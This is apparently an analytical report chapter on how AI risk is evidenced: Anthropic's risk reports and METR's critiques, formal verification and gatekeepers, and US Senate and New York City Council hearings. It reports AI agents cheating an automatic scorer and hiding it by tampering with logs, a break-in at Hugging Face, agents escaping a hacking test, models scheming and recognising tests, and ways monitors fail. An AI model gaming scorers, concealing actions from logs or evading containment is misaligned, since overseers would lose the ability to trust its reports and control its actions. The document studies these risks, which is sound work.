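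A developer can also improve the figure by leaving out premises that the argument depends on. The four-premise version above omits the premise that nobody will steal the weights. Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for several of their assumptions about completeness, and suggest that this kind of uncertainty may be the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. They also avoid setting a numerical limit on risk, because it would make the method look more rigorous than it is. The numbers are probably most useful for finding the weakest premise, where more testing would help most.

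### Anthropic's risk reports

Some laws now require developers to file documents that resemble parts of a safety case. Anthropic has published several voluntary risk reports with a similar structure, and METR has reviewed them in enough detail to show where the arguments are weak.

The pilot report, published in October 2025, assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would sabotage work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Part of the case was an inability claim, that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially if it had to work alone for more than tens of minutes.

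In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR argued that a model might not need to write down anything as simple as a bad goal, so Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss. METR also thought Anthropic was wrong to treat the model's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it was bad at complex tasks. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR's list of problems shrank from 17 minor and six significant ones to nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic said it largely agreed with METR, though not with every concern.

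In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, limited reliability on complex tasks had become a supporting point for a broader claim. Anthropic now argued that its assessment had found no sign of dangerous, coherent goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The first point is reassuring only if the second is true. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the first but gives a verdict of "uncertain" on the second.

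METR's main complaints were that Anthropic had not examined closely enough how evaluation awareness affected its results, and that it had relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees as evidence that the model's abilities were limited. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had not listed the assumption that no other big AI developer would use Claude at scale with poorer safeguards. If one did, Anthropic's conclusion would be much weaker for future models.

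METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic can't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

The disagreement was sharper in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including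 METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the argument did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic had already published a separate assessment of that model's alignment risk in April.

### The report of August 2026

Anthropic's next report is 186 pages long. It makes eight main claims about the risk from misaligned models. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Much of the rest depends on this claim, since a model with such abilities could have hidden the evidence that Anthropic looked for and didn't find. Anthropic acknowledges in the section's limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that evaluation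 awareness may be more common. These are defeaters, though Anthropic doesn't call them that, and it has no complete answer to them.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. During that time, any safety argument that relied on those classifiers had a false premise.

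METR reviewed two parts of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

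METR had much better access when it reviewed the risks from automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second finding may matter more to an official, because a threshold is meant to trigger action before the risk is high.

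Outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. The report also says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, which is when a second reviewer would be most useful.

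### "Safe anyway"

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk. The people involved had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway.

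Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She argued in 2011 that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, and see whether they fail.

Anthropic's reports are open to this criticism. The company was writing about models it already used or sold, and it had every reason to hope the risk was low. METR's reviews also show an awkward pattern, in that METR has repeatedly found fault with the argument and then accepted the conclusion. METR was candid about its reasons and may well have been right each time. But a few weeks of public use without a major incident is the same kind of evidence as the Nimrod's service record, and there is much less of it.

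Defenders of safety cases usually reply that a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge. A reader who learns only that a model scored 30% on a hacking test can't tell what the developer concluded from the score or why. Goemans and colleagues expect explicit reasoning to reveal exactly where people disagree, and METR's reviews support this. METR could object to a miscounted survey answer, an unstated assumption about other developers and a doubtful claim about hidden reasoning because Anthropic had put its argument in writing. Anthropic then fixed some of the problems. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would keep the danger in mind.

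Clymer and colleagues use the same name for a more radical idea, in which regulators would review a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's safety case. This is probably the best answer to Leveson, because somebody's job would be to prove the developer wrong. That person would need nearly as much access as the developer's own staff, and very few outsiders have ever had that much. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking a safety case after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence contradicts it. An auditor who regularly sent test requests through Anthropic's classifiers might have found the gap in much less than eleven months.

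## What mathematical proof could guarantee

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from samples, such as 5,000 test emails or a few weeks of public use, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible case. *Formal verification* uses such a proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have done this for some small but important pieces of software, and some researchers hope to do something similar for powerful AI.

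### A proof that covers every list

Suppose the bank puts a small program between its customer database and its email agent. The program receives a list of account records and the identity of the customer who has logged in. It then does the following:

1. Start with an empty output list.
2. Take each record in turn. If it belongs to the logged-in customer, add it to the output. Otherwise skip it.
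3. When no records are left, pass the output to the agent.

The bank wants to prove that every record in the output belongs to the logged-in customer. This is true at the start, because the output is empty. Suppose it is true just before the program checks a record. If the record belongs to the customer, the program adds it, and the output still contains only that customer's records. If it belongs to someone else, the output doesn't change. Every step therefore preserves the property, so it still holds at the end, however long the list is.

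The proof covers only the property the bank wrote down. A program that always returned an empty list would pass, so the bank must also require it to return all of the customer's own records. The proof assumes that the database names the right owner for each record and that the computer runs the program correctly.

Engineers write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules. Nora Ammann, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that finding a proof is hard, though checking one takes little work. Engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, which is fewer than two lines per person per working day. But between 2012 and 2017,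 a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA produced verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers couldn't break.

### Small changes to small networks

A neural network is also a program, and researchers can prove some things about it. Imagine a tiny network that takes two sensor readings, x and y, and opens a gate if this score is positive:

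2 × max(0, x − y) − 0.5.

When x is 1 and y is 0.5, the score is 0.5. If each reading may be off by up to 0.1, x − y lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the score lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The gate opens for all of the infinitely many readings in that range. If each reading may be off by up to 0.2, the score can fall to −0.3, so the proof correctly fails.

Larger networks contain many units like the "max" in this formula, each of which can be on or off. When a unit could be either, a verification tool has to use a rough estimate or examine both cases. Fifty such units have about a quadrillion combinations. Good tools avoid examining most of them, but the number of combinations is why the work can grow so quickly with the size of the network.

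Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same label when no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Other tasks involve collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The smallest network in the competition had about 100 parameters, and the largest had about 138 million.

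Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem". Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. People also have to trust the tools themselves. The report on the previous year's contest, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), describes a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs of their positive results.

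Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools to handle usefully. Faster tools wouldn't be enough to prove that a frontier model gives no dangerous help, because "dangerous help" has no exact definition. It depends on what someone could do with an answer, and the request may not resemble any known example. A proof about an image classifier can instead use an exact property, that the label stays the same, and an exact set of inputs, the pictures produced by the permitted changes.

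Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, suggests replacing the network with provably correct code where possible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes extracting the algorithm that a network had learned for adding numbers, turning it into ordinary code, and proving that the code adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof is possible because addition has an exact definition, but most tasks people give a chatbot have no such definition.

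### A gatekeeper for an untrusted AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get safety guarantees without understanding a model's weights. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

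Suppose an AI helps run a power grid and proposes sending 40% of a city's demand through one line. The specification limits that line to 500 megawatts, and the world model puts demand between 900 and 1,100 megawatts. The line would carry at most 440 megawatts, 40% of the highest demand, so the verifier can approve the proposal for the whole range. The AI can't carry out a proposal without the verifier's approval.

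Mathematical proof is most attractive for an AI that nobody trusts. A model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested, but a correct proof checker rejects an invalid proof even if the model is deceptive. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the possible gains with past improvements in bridge safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

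Proponents also see political advantages. Officials and the public could read a specification and argue about the level of risk it allows. Countries that distrust one another could check the same proof. Developers could reuse a specification and world model for the next AI system, which would make skipping safety work less tempting. Proposed uses include translating old software into safer programming languages, driving cars, screening DNA orders and managing data centres.

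In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the sceptic Andrew Dickson interprets advocates as promising a 0% failure rate in the physical world, which no engineered system has achieved. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replies that the specification can allow a small probability of harm. That makes the proposal more realistic, but the guarantee still needs an adequate specification, an accurate enough world model, a proof that somebody can find, and a running system that matches the one in the proof.

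### Writing down the harm

For the power line, the specification is a single number. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to formalise. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use a simpler measure in place of harm, but a capable AI may game it.

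Even software can harm things its specification leaves out. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter accepts that engineers can prove a program is free of a certain kind of memory flaw, but sees no way to prove that the program's ordinary-looking requests won't trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. Such a proof would have to include every outside system the program might affect.

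Ammann concedes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that she doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She expects it to work better for power grids and supply chains, where engineers can specify which conditions are dangerous.

Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann's post, complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but current and near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. This is a fair criticism of the broader claims. A safe grid controller would be valuable, but building one would do little to show whether a general-purpose model that millions of people use through ordinary language is safe. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow applications could together protect the infrastructure that a criminal or a rogue AI would attack.

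### Modelling the world

Dickson points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

Ammann replies that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as everything in it is true. The grid model only has to give a range that contains tomorrow's demand. But a wider range can rule out safe actions. If engineers raised the upper limit to 1,300 megawatts to be safer, the line might have to carry 520, and the verifier would reject the AI's proposal even on days when it would have been harmless. A monitor can also track real demand and switch control to a simpler backup system if demand leaves the expected range. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is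 an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too harsh, since a guarantee can depend on a condition that the monitor checks.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that it shows to be safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

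(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the grid controller acts once a minute and ε is one in 10,000. After 10,000 minutes, or about a week, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 37%, even if the proof is flawless. The real probability may be higher, because not every error in the model causes an accident. A 99% guarantee for the week would require an ε of about one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this from observations alone would take nearly six years of data without an error. The proof removes the need to test every proposal, but engineers still need evidence that the model matches the world.

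Safety is harder to prove in biology than in electricity. Advocates have proposed DNA-making machines that provably can't produce dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years, whereas leading researchers in 2022 could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann suggests checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, prefers a machine that provably makes only sequences approved by a biosafety board.

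Omohundro's version is much more practical, but the board decides what is safe and the proof only enforces the board's decision. This fits Hatfield-Dodds's general objection that a world model moves the problem without solving it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes its assumptions explicit. They add that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because a defender has to model every plan that might work, not just the one an attacker needs.

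### Finding the proof

Progress here has been fastest. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf AI models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to write a Lean version of zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. AI can also build verification tools. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to build one in two months, and it took second place in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

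Engineers can therefore hope to verify programs that would once have taken decades of expert work. They can also accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, because the checker doesn't rely on the AI's honesty. David Dalrymple, the programme's founding director, points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof is harder to cheat on than a set of tests, since the code has to be correct in all cases.

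An AI could still satisfy a badly chosen specification, as the program that always returns an empty list does. If the same AI writes the code, the specification and the proof, a person has to check that the specification is worth satisfying. Ammann's 2026 plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, says that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find gaps in them, for example by generating surprising cases that a specification allows.

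Dickson expected AI to help much more with proving than with modelling and specification, where he thought major help would come only with superintelligence. His prediction about proving has held up well, but the one about modelling now looks too pessimistic if read as a firm limit, because AI can already draft models and suggest counterexamples. Ammann still agrees that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

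### Matching the proof to the machine

Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA-making machine with a valid safety proof. Dickson asks how the laboratory would know that the machine matches the proof and has no hidden back door or faulty part. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because its users see only its replies over the internet.

Ammann suggests cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular system, and tamper-resistant hardware. These could help a good deal, but in a 2026 plan Ammann still treats the problem as needing research. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. An official who received a proof would therefore still need some of the access that auditors ask for, if only to confirm what the developer was running.

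### What undecidability rules out

People sometimes argue that a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 makes it impossible to guarantee an AI's safety. Rice showed that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

A perfect leak detector for programs could be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P with no access to customer data, then emails a customer's file to a stranger. The new program leaks exactly when P finishes, so checking it for leaks would determine whether P finishes.

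Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can correctly decide whether any given program is safe, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, such as the bank's record filter. A verifier can also reject everything it can't prove safe, although it will then reject some safe programs too. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro points out that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software if they design their own systems to be verifiable.

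Rice's theorem doesn't make questions about a fixed language model undecidable when its inputs and outputs have a maximum length. The model does a limited amount of calculation and then stops, so in principle someone could try every input. In practice, there are too many inputs to try, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, and there is no specification to check the outputs against. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the case Rice studied, but engineers can still try to prove that those programs can't get past a particular barrier.

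### Verified software around the model

ARIA's £59 million programme has moved towards such barriers. It began in mid-2024 and aimed to show that gatekeepers could work in real industries and to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind them. In late 2025, ARIA dropped its £18 million plan to train specialised AI for this purpose, because it expected general models to acquire many of the same skills, and moved the money to verification tools. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely and had made cybersecurity the programme's first priority.

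ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper around one company's model offers no protection against a similar model that anyone can download and run without one, whereas better-defended software helps against both.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight projects, which share £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its new goal is more modest than the original but much easier to test. Ammann says that an independent red team will attack what the projects produce in every eight-week cycle.

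Containment is a good use of proof because engineers can often state the requirement exactly. Agents escaped from OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026, and a proof that the surrounding software forwarded only permitted traffic might have prevented it. Such a proof wouldn't have helped in Anthropic's tests unless it also covered the connection settings, because the internet connection there was a setup mistake.

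## How lawmakers hear about the limits of testing

Few legislators will read a 186-page risk report or work through a proof. They get most of what they know about testing AI systems from public hearings, private meetings and their own staff. How much they learn depends on who chose the speakers and whether anyone could press those speakers for better answers.

### Hearings, written testimony, briefings and staff

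In the US Congress, a committee's chair picks most of the witnesses for a hearing, though the other party can usually invite at least one. Each witness speaks for about five minutes. Members then take turns asking questions, often for five minutes each, so a senator who gets a vague answer has time for one or two follow-ups. Anyone can watch the recording, and a witness who knowingly lies to the committee commits a crime.

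Witnesses also submit written testimony, which can be much longer and include citations. It is usually the best place to find a witness's exact claim. Members can send written questions after the hearing, but the answers may take weeks.

At a private briefing, the host chooses the speakers and the audience. Lawmakers can admit that they don't understand something, and officials can discuss secrets. The director of national intelligence was among the speakers at senators' first classified briefing on AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *US senators sound slightly overwhelmed at first-ever classified briefing on artificial intelligence* (2023). But privacy doesn't guarantee a good discussion. After technology executives spent three hours with senators behind closed doors in September 2023, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that "All of the senators are sitting there, and ask no questions" (Fortune,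 2023). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, defended the closed format by citing the need for expert advice on a highly technical subject.

Congressional staff learn more slowly but probably learn more, because they can call the same expert repeatedly and compare a company's account with its critics'. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on models that could find and exploit software flaws.

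| | Who chooses the speakers | Who can follow up | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Mostly the chair | Members, for a few minutes each | Video and usually a transcript |
| Written testimony | The committee invites the witness | Members, at the hearing or in writing | The full text |
| Private briefing | The host | Anyone in the room, if time allows | Usually nothing |
| Staff work | Staff, and whoever asks them for a meeting | Staff, for as long as they like | Very little |

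### What Congress heard from 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first testified to the Senate in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT launched. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves out of the developer's control, and independent auditors would say whether each model met the stated thresholds. The senators were friendly, and one asked if Altman would like to run the agency.

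The proposal assumed that auditors could compare a model's scores with a threshold and give a reliable answer. Two months later, in July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same Senate subcommittee that the science of testing and auditing AI was in its infancy. He said developers couldn't easily find all of a model's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, which was what created the risk. Senators therefore heard about the central difficulty from someone with a commercial interest in playing it down.

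Congress also heard from people who thought the alarm was excessive. In December 2023, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies, spoke at a Senate forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The first section of her written statement was headed "Fears about god-like AI" (Omaar, 2023). ITIF (2023) summarised her message to senators as a plea to stay "clear-eyed" about doomsday scenarios.

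Witnesses at the Senate hearing of 17 September 2024 included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff (Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Toner told senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building AI as capable as people. She asked Congress to fund research on how to measure AI systems, support a profession of outside auditors, require more transparency and protect whistleblowers. Saunders said that OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous abilities but had repeatedly put release ahead of rigour. Their complaint differed from Amodei's, because better science would help with the problem he described but wouldn't stop a company from cutting short the tests it already had.

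Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. Asked about having a federal agency set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it", though he conceded it could help. Licensing a handful of the most capable models isn't quite the same as vetting every release, so the two appearances don't flatly contradict each other. Still, a senator who heard both could reasonably conclude that Altman's view of regulation had changed much more than the science of testing had.

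### Sanders's closed briefing

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress proposed bills within days but were slow to question anyone in public. In a letter on 10 August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) urged the Speaker of the House to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported in early September that the Senate's August recess would last until 14 September.

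Two days after the recess ended, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a private briefing for senators of both parties. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* described a planned one-hour session with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern neural networks; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI.

*Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026), a report in the Greek edition of HuffPost, confirms that the briefing took place and that Hinton attended. It reports that he warned as he left that there was perhaps a year left to set limits. Tegmark spoke to Fox afterwards, and in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) he says lawmakers are taking the risks more seriously and calls for an "FDA for AI", after the American drug regulator. There seems to be no public list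 of the senators who attended. An AI-written summary published with Fourlis's article adds that Senator Rand Paul objected to Hinton's idea of requiring off switches in advanced models, but the site warns that such summaries may contain mistakes.

The Canadian Senate did much better when Hinton testified to one of its committees in February 2026, because it published a verbatim record in English and French (Senate of Canada, 2026). Anyone who thinks he misled the Canadian senators can quote the sentence. Hardly anybody outside the room in Washington can know whether he exaggerated there or whether a senator made a good objection.

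### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

Two weeks later, a subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican, held a public hearing on attacks by AI agents. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses:

- Chris Painter, president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
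- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment from hackers
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group

Hawley had also invited Altman, who declined. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI says that the invitation arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but those meetings were no substitute for testimony, since the public couldn't hear what OpenAI told the members or compare it with Painter's account. Hawley had also sent the company 16 written questions. According to IAPP, the answers were due on 1 October, the day after the hearing.

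Painter described what METR had learned about the Hugging Face incident. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. The agents found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to conceal it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

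A listener could easily take this to mean that the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff. According to Greenblatt's written investigation, they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. That is still a serious problem, but it is a different one from agents hiding from their owners and needs different remedies.

Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody knows how many such incidents go unreported. Painter couldn't have answered that. He also couldn't have told the senators whether OpenAI had fixed its safeguards, because METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover them. Only someone from OpenAI could have answered, and no one from the company testified.

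Hobbhahn said that models already scheme, meaning that they knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. He also said that developers were improving models faster than researchers were improving the tools to monitor them. He wanted independent evaluations throughout a model's development, closer monitoring, and some way to keep models' reasoning readable. Apollo would presumably get more work if independent evaluations were required, but plenty of the same advice comes from people who don't run evaluations.

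Kokotajlo (2026) published his spoken statement in full as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He said the study of AI alignment is more like psychology than engineering, and warned that companies may think they have solved a problem when they have only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later". He complained that METR had got six days on OpenAI's premises to look at one incident out of several. He mainly proposed much more transparency and a cut in the share of computing power that companies use to automate AI research, for example from about half to 10%.

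Much of the senators' interest was in who should pay. Hawley wanted a simple rule: "if you break it, you pay for it." Ohm thought that existing negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection law might cover some cases, but that criminal law would be hard to apply because it usually requires proof of human intent. For physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, he urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a developer pays even if nobody can show that it was careless. The evaluators didn't dwell on one advantage of this approach, which is that a court can apply it after an accident even if nobody measured the model's safety beforehand. But the developer must be able to pay for the damage and someone must be alive to sue, so strict liability is much better suited to the hacking of a company than to a pandemic.

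Gaudette testified that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, rather than inventing new ways to attack them. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had steered an attacker towards the network that ran a water utility's equipment and tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He added that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly.

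### The dispute over China

Despite the witnesses' testimony about testing, several senators doubted that the United States could risk slowing down. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Rick Scott, another Republican, warned repeatedly about the Chinese Communist Party. Gary Peters, a Democrat, thought policymakers were stuck "between a rock and a hard place".

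Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, found the premise odd. He said China has severely restricted the internet and social media, and asked why its government would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. It's a good question, but a government that controls what its citizens read may still race to build capable models. None of the five witnesses specialized in China, so the senators were mostly exchanging assumptions.

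Sanders had tried to fill that gap in April with a public panel of American and Chinese scientists. Responsible Statecraft reports that congressional staff and progressive activists made up most of the audience, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders beforehand for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". A senator who wants to know what Chinese regulators would accept will often need to hear from Chinese experts.

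### New York asks for a number

On 5 October, all 51 members of the New York City Council were called to a hearing on AI, the first hearing of that kind since 2022. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, names the companies' representatives: Logan Graham of Anthropic, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Shane Cahill of Meta and Alice Friend of Google. SpaceXAI had responded to a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone.

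Three former employees also testified. Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that the council, which rarely issues subpoenas, subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and that Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, volunteered. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Only an insider could have told the council that, and it matters for deciding how far to trust a company's own controls.

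The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Dwyer answered "I don't know" and added that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was remotely acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best".

The former employees did give odds. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". These are personal judgements rather than test results, and equally well-informed people give much lower estimates. A councillor could easily have left thinking that the critics had measured something the companies were refusing to disclose.

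### Three statements beside the research

Kokotajlo told the Senate that models increasingly know when they are being tested, so their behaviour in evaluations "will soon provide almost no evidence" about how they will behave in novel situations. Suppose an official starts with even odds that a model is safe, and that an unsafe one would misbehave in 5% of real situations. A hundred tests with no misbehaviour would raise the official's confidence that the model is safe to over 99% if an unsafe model couldn't recognise tests, but only to 62% if it could recognise nine in ten and always behaved well in those.

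So Kokotajlo's logic is sound, and Apollo similarly found that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about its alignment either way. But the measured effects are mostly smaller than Kokotajlo's sentence implies. Suspecting a test changed o3's rate of covert actions by a factor of less than two. Hsu and Arnesen found that six models behaved *worse* in tests than in real use. Bad behaviour in a test is still worth knowing about, and a model can't fake a skill it lacks. The claim is strongest for "novel future situations", partly because tests provide little evidence about situations that don't resemble them, even if the model suspects nothing, which is a reason Kokotajlo didn't give.

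He also cited the Hugging Face agents, which he said had "apparently" had reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations. Five days later, Gioino quoted him in *New York* making the same claim without "apparently". The example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because METR had already reported unusually frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, which gave attentive readers some warning.

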